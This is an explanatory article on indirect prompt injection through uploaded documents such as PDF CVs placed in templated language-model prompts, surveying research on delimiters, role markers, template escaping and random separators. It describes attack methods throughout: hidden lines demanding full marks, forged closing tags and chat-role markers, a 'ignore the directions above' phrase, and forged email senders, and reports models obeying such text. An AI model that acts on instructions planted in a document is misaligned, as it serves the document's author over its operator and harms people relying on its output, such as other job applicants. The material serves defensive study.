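# Security risks of putting user-supplied documents such as PDFs into a templated language model prompt

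## How an uploaded document reaches the model

Many applications handle uploaded documents the same way. A person uploads a file, the application copies its text into a prompt that a developer wrote in advance, and the language model's answer goes to a person or another program. This makes documents convenient for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The model may act on those instructions as if they came from the developer or the user.

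A prompt template is prewritten text with one or more slots that the application fills at run time. The document's text goes into one of these slots. A document is untrusted if someone who wants to influence the model may have written its contents. This includes nearly every file from outside an organisation, even harmless ones, because the application cannot tell harmless files from malicious ones at upload.

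### One CV, from upload to score

An employer might use an application that scores CVs from 1 to 10 against a job description. When an applicant uploads a two-page PDF through the employer's careers page, the application must first convert it to text, a step called extraction. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page, which makes hidden text possible.

The developer can write the extraction step or leave it to the company that runs the model. OpenAI's *File inputs* documentation says an application can read a file itself and send the contents as text, or it can send the PDF. If it sends the PDF, OpenAI's software extracts the text, makes an image of each page and passes both to the model, so the document's words reach the model twice. Anthropic's *PDF support* documentation describes the same process for its Claude models. The CV application here takes the simpler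 route of reading the file itself and sending only text.

Long files may not reach the model whole, though a CV is far too short for this to matter. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, when several uploads together exceed 110,000 tokens (the units in which models count text), the product splits 55,000 tokens evenly among the documents, then another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each remains. The rest goes only to a search index, so a sentence deep inside a long report may reach the model only if a search retrieves it.

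The CV application then inserts the extracted text into the prompt template by simply joining strings of text. It takes the template up to the slot, appends the extracted text, and appends the rest of the template. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Willison (2022) remarked with some surprise that developers built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model this way.

```
You help a recruiter compare applicants with a vacancy.
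Score the CV below from 1 to 10 for how well it fits the
job description. Reply with the number, then one sentence
giving the reason.

Job description:
Data engineer. At least three years of Python and SQL.
Experience with cloud storage is an advantage.

The CV is between the two tags.
<cv>
Maria Lindqvist
Data analyst, Northbank Insurance, 2022 to 2026
Wrote weekly claims reports in SQL. Moved two reporting
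jobs from spreadsheets to Python.
BSc Statistics, 2021
</cv>
```

The applicant wrote everything between the tags. The developer wrote the rest, except for the job description, which the employer supplied through a separate slot. The tags are delimiters, which mark where inserted text begins and ends. They are ordinary characters, so a CV can contain them too.

Suppose the applicant ends her CV with a one-line instruction to the scorer to award full marks. That line enters the assembled prompt inside the tags, with the rest of the CV. No software has malfunctioned, and the prompt has the structure the developer intended.

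Most developers divide a template between two messages. Standing instructions, here the opening paragraph, go into the system prompt, which the developer writes and users normally do not see. The job description and the CV go into a user message. This separates the document from the developer's instructions, but not always from the user's own words. In Anthropic's code examples, the PDF and the question about it are in the same user message, so the label that identifies the user's words also covers the file.

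The chat format then turns the system, user and tool messages, with their roles, into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, which the model handles as a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like other language models of its kind. The chat format often adds control tokens, which, according to Hugging Face, let the model recognise the structure of the chat. Control tokens with vocabulary entries used only for this purpose are called reserved tokens. In the CV application, one marker opens the system message before the first line of the prompt above, another opens the user message before the job description, and a third, after the closing tag, shows that the model's reply comes next.

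The applicant, whom the developer has never met, has written nearly all of the text the model reads. Anthropic estimates 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens for a typical PDF page, so a two-page CV contributes 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, while the short template above contributes perhaps a hundred.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a proposal for protecting CV screening, states the weakness as a formal condition. Let *I* be the region of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions and *D* the region that holds the candidate's material. An injection requires some piece of candidate text *t* such that *t* ⊆ *I*, meaning that candidate text ends up among the instructions. An application that joins a CV directly onto its instructions, with no tags, meets this condition for every CV it processes. The example above formally does not, because the whole CV sits between tags. But *I* and *D* are regions of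 the developer's layout, and the model has only the sequence and whatever it learned in training about tags and roles. It may therefore still follow a line inside the tags as an order. Whether it does can't be determined from the layout alone and has to be tested on the particular model.

The model produces its reply one token at a time. In the CV application, the reply might be a score of 6 and a sentence about SQL. Ordinary software then extracts the score, stores it beside the applicant's name and sorts the list. Commercial systems often have more stages. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that parse a CV into fields such as skills, experience and education, then apply keyword rules to those fields. Parsing may remove a bare command to hire the applicant, but a false skill would pass through.

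A person may also review the model's output. At hireEZ, the recruiting company that supplied the CVs for that research, humans make all the final screening decisions, according to a Duke University article by Kingery (2026), *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. This helps guard against hiring someone because of a manipulated score, but it does less for an applicant whom the manipulated CV pushed down the list, if nobody reads that far.

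### Where the terms come from

A Twitter user mentioned a "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, but the term came into general use that September, after Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments with GPT-3 and Willison proposed the name on his blog the next day. Goodside's prompt asked for a translation from English to French. The text to translate contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, which the model did. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks the model must ignore, but the model still output the taunt.

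Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A program is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a database command by joining its own text to text a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the database runs that command too. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the username to the database separately. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, and that text in the data field could still redirect the model. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that a reliable separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

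In these early cases the attacker was the person who typed the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. It argued that when an application fetches outside material for a model, whoever wrote that material can reach the model without any access to the application. The routes it listed were web pages that a search retrieves, emails that an assistant processes automatically, text that a user copies and pastes without reading closely, and collections of personal or company files.

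"Not What You've Signed Up For" reports attacks on mock applications, built on OpenAI models with tools such as search, email and memory, and on two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser. The researchers put instructions into an HTML comment, a part of a page's code that the browser does not display, and these instructions steered the conversation, usually for the rest of the session. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they arrived inside a page. The researchers also induced false summaries of search results and warned that the same could happen when models work with medical, financial or legal files. Injections against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, worked in small examples but lost much of their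 effect inside larger programs.

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible against the systems of early 2023, but they didn't measure how often it succeeded, and later models have been trained against it. The description of the mechanism remains accurate because applications still put outside text and instructions into one sequence. In May 2023, Hackaday's *Get that dream job with a bit of text injection* reported that Greshake was applying the idea to job applications, adding text to a PDF CV so that an AI screener would see the perfect candidate.

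### Who attacks whom

An uploaded file involves its author, the uploader, the application's operator and whoever relies on the model's answer. Different pairings of these people produce quite different attacks.

An uploader may attack the application itself, perhaps to read the developer's hidden instructions, use the model for something the developer did not intend, or make the product say something embarrassing. Willison got a model to print the full text of its translation prompt this way. In the same month, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and make a mock threat against the US president. Those attackers used short messages, but a file can contain the same words. The uploader controls the file and often a typed question too. He sees each answer, so he can keep trying until something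 works, and he doesn't need to hide anything. If the template contains no secrets and the model has no tools or private data, he mostly gets a strange answer to his own question.

A third party may instead attack an innocent uploader by writing a document and putting it where others will find it. The attacker controls neither the template nor the question, and the instructions have to be inconspicuous because the victim may look at the page. However, the attacker can often get the same commercial product and test the attack on it. In a July 2026 entry in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a case reported by the researcher Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter the text a user was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document, which could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before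 publication, and Willison reported no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack.

The aim can be simple advertising. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin uploaded a report on banks' tokenised deposits that contained hidden text promoting a company called RWA.io, and asked four chatbots a question worded to match it. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named the company. Claude also named it but warned of the hidden instructions, and Gemini gave a different answer. One question per chatbot is too few to show how often such an attack works, and Turrin could not tell whether Gemini had resisted the text or would have answered differently anyway. OpenAI warns, in a help page passage quoted by Willison, that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response in Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits what an attacker can extract.

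The CV application is another case, in which the uploader misleads an organisation that relies on the score. The candidate wants a better score than their qualifications deserve. Barach observes that the person being evaluated supplies the evaluator's input. The candidate controls the whole file, including its formatting, metadata and character encoding, but not the operator's prompt, the code or the model. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that the candidate knows employers commonly use automated screening, but not how this employer's system extracts text or what its template says. The candidate also cannot send it test queries. The added text therefore has to work in a prompt the candidate has never seen, and survive extraction while staying invisible to a recruiter who opens the file. Kingery's article quotes one of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, saying that any use of AI to score,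 filter or decide could face similar attacks, and its examples include conference paper review, electronic exams and visa applications.

The identity of the uploader is a poor guide to whether a file is safe. If a recruiter receives the CV by email and uploads it herself, the candidate is a third party and the recruiter an innocent uploader, but the file and the prompt are the same as if the candidate had uploaded it. Some candidates may not intend an attack at all. Chen also told Kingery that applicants may have used CV templates that already contained hidden text.

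The situations also differ in who is likely to notice the manipulation. A user who asks for a summary and gets an advertisement may find the answer odd. A recruiter who sees a score of 8 that should have been a 5, with a plausible explanation beside it, is unlikely to notice, and the applicant, the only person who knows about the manipulation, has no reason to report it.

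## What counts as escaping the template

Template escape occurs whenever document text makes the model depart from the template's task. In the CV application, a forged boundary, an instruction that the model obeys, or misleading content in Maria Lindqvist's CV could divert the model from its scoring task.

A forged boundary imitates the end of the slot or the start of a more trusted message. The CV might contain its own copy of the closing tag, followed by a "revised scoring rule" written in the developer's tone. If the model mistakes the copy for the real tag, the rule seems to come from the developer.

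A plain instruction can work without breaking the template's boundary. In the earlier example, the line asking for full marks sits between the tags with the rest of the CV, and the model awards a 10 anyway. But imitating the chat format can make such instructions more effective. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) raised average attack success on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for models with tools, from 5.18% to 32.05% by wrapping plain-text instructions in this way.

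Misleading content contains no instructions, but it becomes template escape when the model gives the document's words an authority that the task does not give them. For example, Lindqvist's CV might state that the employer's hiring manager has already interviewed her and rated her the strongest candidate. The model still scores the CV, but it treats the applicant's claim as the employer's finding. An ordinary lie is different. If she claims five years of Python experience and has two, a model that gives her an 8 has done its task on false evidence, as a human recruiter might.

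Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express a similar distinction formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the application itself generates, *U* the data an attacker can influence, and *A* the attacker's addition to *U*. The symbol ‖ means that one text contains the other as an addition, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output:

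```
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (T, U))
Data injection:         LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ A, U))
```

Instruction injection makes the model behave as if the attacker had written part of the instructions, while data injection leaves it doing the user's task but working from facts the attacker supplied. Data injection succeeded in up to 50% of attempts against defences that held instruction injection to 0.7% or less. Those data injection attacks imitated the delimiters around trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, so they combined misleading content with a forged boundary.

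Only the forged boundary resembles an escape in ordinary software, where an attacker supplies characters that a parser, the component that works out the structure of a text, reads as the end of a value. Whatever follows then occupies a different place in the structure. When a model obeys an instruction in the document, the structure doesn't change, and a program that checked the assembled CV prompt would find every tag in order. Even the forged boundary is only a loose parallel, because a parser accepts only exact syntax. Choi and colleagues found that models also accept inexact delimiters, including ones that software had already rewritten so that a parser would treat them as plain characters.

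### Why fixed text does not fix the task

A developer might reasonably think that a fixed template keeps the model on its task. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer wrote the template, and an uploaded file cannot change it.
2. The template states the task and identifies the text between the tags as a CV.
3. The application puts the file's text into the slot and nowhere else.
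4. The words that state the task determine what the model does, and the text in the slot only supplies material for it.

If all the premises were true, the model would score the CV whatever it contained. The first three are true of the CV application. The third remains true when a CV contains a forged closing tag, because the developer's code still sets where the slot begins and ends, even if the model reads the boundaries differently.

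The fourth premise is false. A language model calculates the probability of each next token from the whole sequence before it. The reply therefore depends on the document as well as the template text around it, and the developer controls only the template text. The application needs this dependence to give different CVs different scores. But nothing in the calculation restricts a CV's influence to the evidence it offers about the applicant.

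*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) shows that attention combines the developer's text with the document's. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention gives each position a weighted sum of information from earlier positions. At the position where the model produces its reply, that sum includes information from both the developer's tokens and the document's tokens, and the model works with the total. Setting the document's weights to zero would stop every injection, but the model could then no longer read the CV.

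A weaker premise is that training makes a model likely to follow the template. This is often true, but the frequency needs to be tested for each model and each kind of document.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, work because the database parses the command before it receives the user's input. Suppose a program looks up an applicant by name. It first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses this command, which fixes its structure, including which table to search and which column to compare. It then receives the name as a value for the placeholder, so a quotation mark is just another character to match against stored names. If someone enters a complete database command as a name, the database searches for an applicant with that name and finds none.

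With a prompt, the model receives the instructions and the document in one sequence, and no equivalent step settles what the instructions mean before the model processes the document. The model also has to interpret the CV, including any requests in it, whereas the database only has to compare the name.

On 8 December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He also uses the example of a CV with hidden text. He calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because security professionals who accept it may expect a fix like parameterised queries. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

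David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but for language models he recommends limiting what a confused model can do. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which was described in the 1990s but was most exploited around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection.

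His argument shows that the technology has no built-in separation between instructions and data, but not how well a model can learn one. A system that only predicts tokens could still learn to predict, very reliably, the reply of someone who ignores commands in CVs. Testing is needed to find out how close models come to this.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure. They treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. Each test has a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. The separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instruction:

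```
separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

Here *D* measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that just joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe across the join would change nothing. A model that carried out the probe only when it appeared in the instruction would score high.

Nobody can compare all possible outputs of a real model, so the researchers check for a single word, called a witness, that indicates the model answered the probe. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is the answer, "murder", which is very unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis. Among the cases in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, the empirical separation score is the share in which it does not appear when the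 probe is in the data. The utility score is the share of all cases in which the model answers the probe when it is in the instruction.

Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such cases. The system prompt served as the instruction and the user message as the data. The researchers also selected a prompt wording for each model that marked the data or told the model not to follow it. Selected results, in per cent:

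| Model | Separation, plain prompt | Separation, selected prompt | Utility, plain prompt | Utility, selected prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | 83.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 36.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 |

Of the probes that GPT-4 could answer when they were given as instructions, it also answered about four in five when they were placed in the data under the plain prompt. The selected wording reduced this to about one in twenty, which is still roughly 400 cases. Greater capability alone did not make models better at separating instructions from data, and the researchers suggest that small models scored higher partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once. Further training raised the average separation score of the seven open models to 95.5%,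 but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped generate the dataset. Developers train models to answer requests in user messages, so placing the data there puts them at a disadvantage. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses the same dataset, notes that searching for the witness can overcount failures, since the word may occur inside another word or the model may quote the probe without following it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything would also appear to ignore every probe. Zverev and colleagues exclude that case by counting only probes the model answers when they are given as instructions. Neither of their scores measures whether the model did anything useful with the data, so a model that answered every instruction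 and never read the CV could score 100% on both.

The probes are also harmless questions that contain no forged boundaries or false facts. The score therefore measures the general tendency of models from 2024 to obey text in the data, not the success rate of attacks on current models.

### Roles inferred from style

A model that answers the crow question may have mistaken the data for an instruction, or it may have identified the source correctly and answered anyway. The output alone is not enough to tell which happened. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates this using the numbers a model computes internally for each token.

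They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning, and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe (unrelated to the probes in SEP), to recognise the role from the model's internal numbers. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. In real conversations, it also responded to style. In one conversation about gardening, it gave passages of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text.

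In the test most relevant to documents, Ye and colleagues relabelled user-style text as tool output, the role that normally carries outside material. Across 200 conversations tested on each of four models, the classifier still assigned this text a 76–88% probability of being user text. The researchers conclude that models identify a speaker by cues an attacker can copy, such as style or a plain statement that the user wrote the following text.

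They then tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, they varied the framing around a fixed command hidden in a web page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text. Varying the framing changed both the words around the command and its apparent role, so the correlation does not prove that role confusion caused every success.

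Role markers evidently carry authority of their own, even though style can override a genuine label, so it goes too far to say that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept the characters of forged markers the same and changed only whether the model received them as reserved or ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. Ye and colleagues examined internal numbers only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their explanation may not apply unchanged to the largest systems.

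A model that was better at telling roles apart would help the CV application only if the job description and the CV had different roles. The application puts both in the same user message, so a line in the CV that sounds like the recruiter matches the recruiter's text in both style and role label.

### Manuals, letters and honest praise

Many harmless documents contain instructions, so the presence of commands cannot define an attack. Whether the model should follow them depends on the task. A coffee machine manual, for example, includes steps such as filling the tank and pressing a button. If the template asks for a summary, the model should report these steps, and it has escaped the template if it starts answering as though someone had told it to make coffee. If the user instead asks an assistant to configure a device by following the manual, the assistant should carry out the steps.

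A letter that asks for a reply is harder to classify, because its request may be addressed to the user, the assistant or both. Zverev and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3-medium, acting as an email client, was told to summarise emails and never act on requests in them. A colleague's friendly message about a team event asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one. The message was not an attack, but the model still departed from its task.

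In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested such letters under two user requests. When the user had authorised replies, Llama-3.3-70B correctly sent one in over 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed prior authorisation. The researchers object to describing prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, because an assistant often has to act on what other people write. Whether a reply is appropriate depends on what the user delegated, which can't be determined from the letter alone.

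Suppose a model scores CVs against a job description, and an applicant truthfully writes that her manager ranked her first among twelve analysts. The sentence contains no request, and it is evidence of fit, so a somewhat higher score is a proper result of the task. If the sentence is false, the model may give the same score for the same reason, and the fault lies in the evidence. But if the score rises merely because the CV repeats "outstanding" a dozen times, the model has stopped comparing the applicant with the job description, even if she believes every word. Whether the model has escaped the template therefore depends on what the task allowed the text to count for, not on the applicant's honesty.

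### Whether perfect separation is possible

Pant and colleagues claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. They ask how accurately anyone could tell the two sources apart from those representations alone. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error is

```
error = ½ × (1 − TV)
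```

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Perfect recognition requires no overlap. At the input there is plenty, because a word such as "write" starts as the same vector in a template and in a CV. In later layers, where context has changed the vectors, the overlap is an assumption of the proof.

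An attacker can reword or re-encode a text in endlessly many ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so training alone cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. A model may still behave correctly on wordings that nobody tested, so Pant and colleagues' conclusion that it must fail on some of them does not follow. In their own experiment, two small models refused all five injections. Their theorem also concerns decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool, so it does not cover a CV score.

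Other designs fall outside the theorem. A model could process instructions and data through separate components, or ordinary software could decide which actions the model may take. Pant and colleagues also cite ASIDE, a design that gives instruction and data tokens different vectors from the first layer onwards, so an attacker cannot forge the source of text in a document. This restores part of the protection that a parameterised query provides. But the model still has to read the CV, and its training still determines whether it obeys a command that it correctly recognises as part of the CV.

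Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer an argument that applies even if the model always knows who wrote what. For example, an email might request a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The claim could be true or invented by an attacker, and everything the assistant can observe is the same in both cases. The assistant must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. The attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the assistant blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

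An assistant can tell the two cases apart by checking the claim, for example in the employer's approval records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that indistinguishable cases exist in every application, but they expect such cases to become more common as assistants act with less supervision. Their experiments do show that unverified claims can be effective. An attacking model, allowed up to 15 attempts per run, wrote emails that often contained a forged earlier message from the user. These emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

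The two impossibility arguments therefore set different limits. A new architecture could let a model reliably determine which words came from the CV, but not whether Lindqvist's manager really ranked her first. If an application lets true claims raise a score, some false ones will raise it too unless someone checks them.

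## Forged delimiters and role markers

The CV application builds its prompt by joining strings, but many developers use a template engine, a library that fills a template's named slots at run time. Template engines come from web development, where they insert strangers' text into web pages. To do this safely, they escape the text, which means replacing characters that have a function in HTML with codes that a browser displays as plain characters. Escaping can also stop a CV from forging the end of its slot, but it works against only some markers.

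### Escaping in the template engine

Handlebars, a widely used engine that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit supports for prompts, can insert text in two ways. Double braces around a slot's name insert the text escaped, and triple braces insert it raw. If Maria Lindqvist's CV contains a copy of the closing tag, the two forms give different prompts:

```
Slot in the template    Text in the CV    Text in the prompt
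{{{cv}}}  (raw)         </cv>             </cv>
{{cv}}    (escaped)     </cv>             &lt;/cv&gt;
```

Handlebars also escapes ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs. It leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs unescaped because they are harmless in HTML, but prompts use these characters as markers too. Some chat formats put role markers in square brackets. Other prompts label the speakers "Human:" and "Assistant:", or give each role a Markdown heading, which starts with hash signs.

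In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) first tested escaping without a model, by passing forged markers through the template engine and counting how many came out unchanged. Escaping altered every marker built from angle brackets but left Markdown headings and "Human:" labels unchanged, so for those the escaped and raw prompts were identical. Meta's Llama 2 format uses both angle and square brackets, and two of its six markers survived. Rashidi concludes that three of seven marker families are fully exposed, but the survival counts support only two, and one of the seven is a control attack with no markers.

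Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, using 16 scenarios such as summarising a document, sorting email and reviewing code. Each template held a secret that the model must not reveal, a legitimate task and one slot for untrusted text. In one attack the text told the model to drop the task and print a code word, and in the other it told the model to reveal the secret. Every family had its own template, with a forged turn in the same style. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model printed the code word, first with raw and then with escaped insertion:

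| Markers used | Markers that survive escaping | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (control) | – | 96 → 94 | 88 → 90 | 100 → 100 |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 100 → 100 | 88 → 88 | 88 → 88 |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 2 of 2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 98 |
| Llama 2 format | 2 of 6 | 88 → 52 | 33 → 0 | 100 → 94 |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | 0 of 2 | 96 → 94 | 15 → 10 | 88 → 90 |
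| Llama 3 format | 0 of 3 | 100 → 100 | 56 → 12 | 100 → 94 |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 100 → 100 | 94 → 75 | 100 → 94 |

The fourth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, printed the code word in 0% of trials for every family. The effect of escaping is clearest in GPT-4o mini, because it followed some attacks and not others. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed nearly all of them, including the bare instruction, so disabling the markers could change little. The attack on the secret succeeded less often, in 13% to 35% of raw trials on the three OpenAI models. Escaping made no statistically significant difference to the total for any of the three.

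On GPT-4o mini, the bare instruction in the control succeeded more often than the forged Llama 3, Llama 2 or ChatML turns, even when those turns were inserted raw. Each family also had a different template, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forged markers. It still makes the most impressive result in the table, the fall from 56% to 12%, less convincing, because an attacker whose markers come out garbled can leave them out, and Rashidi did not test how well a bare instruction works inside the Llama 3 template.

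The models are old or small, and each percentage in the table comes from 16 scenarios, each run three times. Rashidi also sent the whole filled template as one user message, including the developer's instructions and the ban on revealing the secret, while the real system prompt contained only a generic sentence about being helpful. An application that puts its instructions in the system prompt would give the model another cue to distinguish them from the document. However, the results may understate the risk for some applications, because the forged markers reached these models as ordinary text. Rashidi expects raw insertion to be more dangerous where the software turns such text into reserved tokens.

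Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on, since it has no downside, and separately neutralising the markers of whatever format the application uses. Escaped markers can still affect a model, though. GPT-4o mini obeyed 75% of the attacks whose XML-style tags escaping had turned into HTML codes.

### When the document becomes part of the template

Template engines have a second weakness that does not involve the language model. A CV might contain the engine's own syntax, such as a name in double braces. This is normally harmless because the engine parses the template first, then inserts the CV as a value without parsing the result again, so the braces appear unchanged in the prompt. Parameterised queries are safe for the same reason.

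This protection disappears if the application treats document text as a template. Suppose a developer pastes the CV into the template and then runs the engine to fill in the job description. The engine will also evaluate any template expressions in the CV. Depending on the engine, such an expression may read the program's internal data or run code on the server. Because the attack doesn't depend on how the model responds, a working attack succeeds every time.

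LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a flaw of this type. GitHub's advisory, *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates*, published on 20 November 2025, rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10. According to PyPA's 2026 copy of the advisory, an attacker who supplied the template could read Python object attributes and dictionary entries but could not call functions. If the application passed only plain strings to the template, the attacker gained little. If it passed chat message objects, the attacker could follow a chain of attributes to the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

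The flaw affected only applications that accepted the template itself from an untrusted source. The CV application is therefore safe from this attack as long as its template is fixed and the CV is inserted only as the value of a slot.

LangChain's developers fixed the main flaw by accepting only simple names in slots. They also restricted Jinja2, a more powerful template engine that LangChain supports, but withdrew that restriction because it broke existing templates. They advise against using Jinja2 with templates from untrusted sources. GitHub's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026) disclosed in April that some of LangChain's template classes still did not enforce the simple-name rule.

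### Random delimiters

Escaping is meant to disable a forged boundary. A developer can also make the real boundary unpredictable by wrapping each CV in delimiters that contain a random string. If the software generates the string after an applicant writes her CV, she cannot copy it into the document.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a version of this called polymorphic prompt assembling, in which the application picks a random pair of separators from a pool of 84 for each request. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) reports that attacks in the original tests succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 8.17% of the time on Llama 3. However, anyone can read the pool in the project's public code, and a separator that leaks in one answer remains valid for later requests.

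Dorzhiev and Liu instead generate a new pair for every request:

```
opening = first 24 digits of SHA-256("BEGIN:" + time + session + nonce)
closing = first 24 digits of SHA-256("END:"   + time + session + nonce)
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. The nonce is 16 random bytes that the application generates for each request. The digits are hexadecimal, so each separator has 2⁹⁶ possible values, and an attacker who doesn't know the nonce has practically no chance of guessing one. Anyone who can read the time, session and nonce in the server's logs could reconstruct both separators, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key in real deployments.

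Tests on Llama-3.3-70B compared the separator pool with fresh separators in 16 cases. One attack, which disguised its instruction by replacing letters with digits and added a note of urgency, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the pool and 38 of 100 against fresh separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded in 45 and 38 of 100 attempts, a difference that chance could explain. On Llama, the success rate was also lower with fresh separators for an attack that split its instruction into pieces (13%, down from 87%) and for one that combined several techniques (20%, down from 40%), though each rate came from only 30 attempts.

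The new separators' unpredictability probably did not cause these drops. The attacks were fixed texts written without knowledge of the separators and did not try to copy them, so making the separators harder to copy would not have weakened the attacks. The model also leaked no separator in any of those runs. The new separators look different from those in the pool, and the Llama model may have treated a line of equals signs, a capitalised word and a long number as a clearer boundary.

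The leakage tests show the effect of randomness more directly. An attack that inserted imitation separators got the model to repeat a real one in 47% of attempts when separators came from the pool, and in none when they were fresh. An open request to repeat the separator succeeded every time in both settings. A leaked separator is useless for the next request if the application uses fresh ones. But the result also shows that a model can find the separator from a description, so a document might refer to it without containing a copy.

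Random delimiters prevent an attacker from copying the boundary exactly, but they cannot stop an instruction that stays inside the document's slot in the template. How much weight a model gives to any delimiter depends on the model's training.

### Approximate delimiters

How well a secret delimiter works also depends on whether the model rejects close imitations. Models often accept them, and Choi and colleagues, who distinguish instruction injection from data injection, built their attacks on this weakness.

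One example is an email assistant whose email tool returns each message in JSON, a format that separates names and values with quotation marks, colons and braces. The email service fills in the sender's address, but the sender controls the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, with a trusted person's address as the second sender. The tool escapes the quotation marks in the body by placing a backslash before each, so any JSON parser still reads the result as one email from the attacker. However, the model may process the text as two emails and attribute the second to the trusted person.

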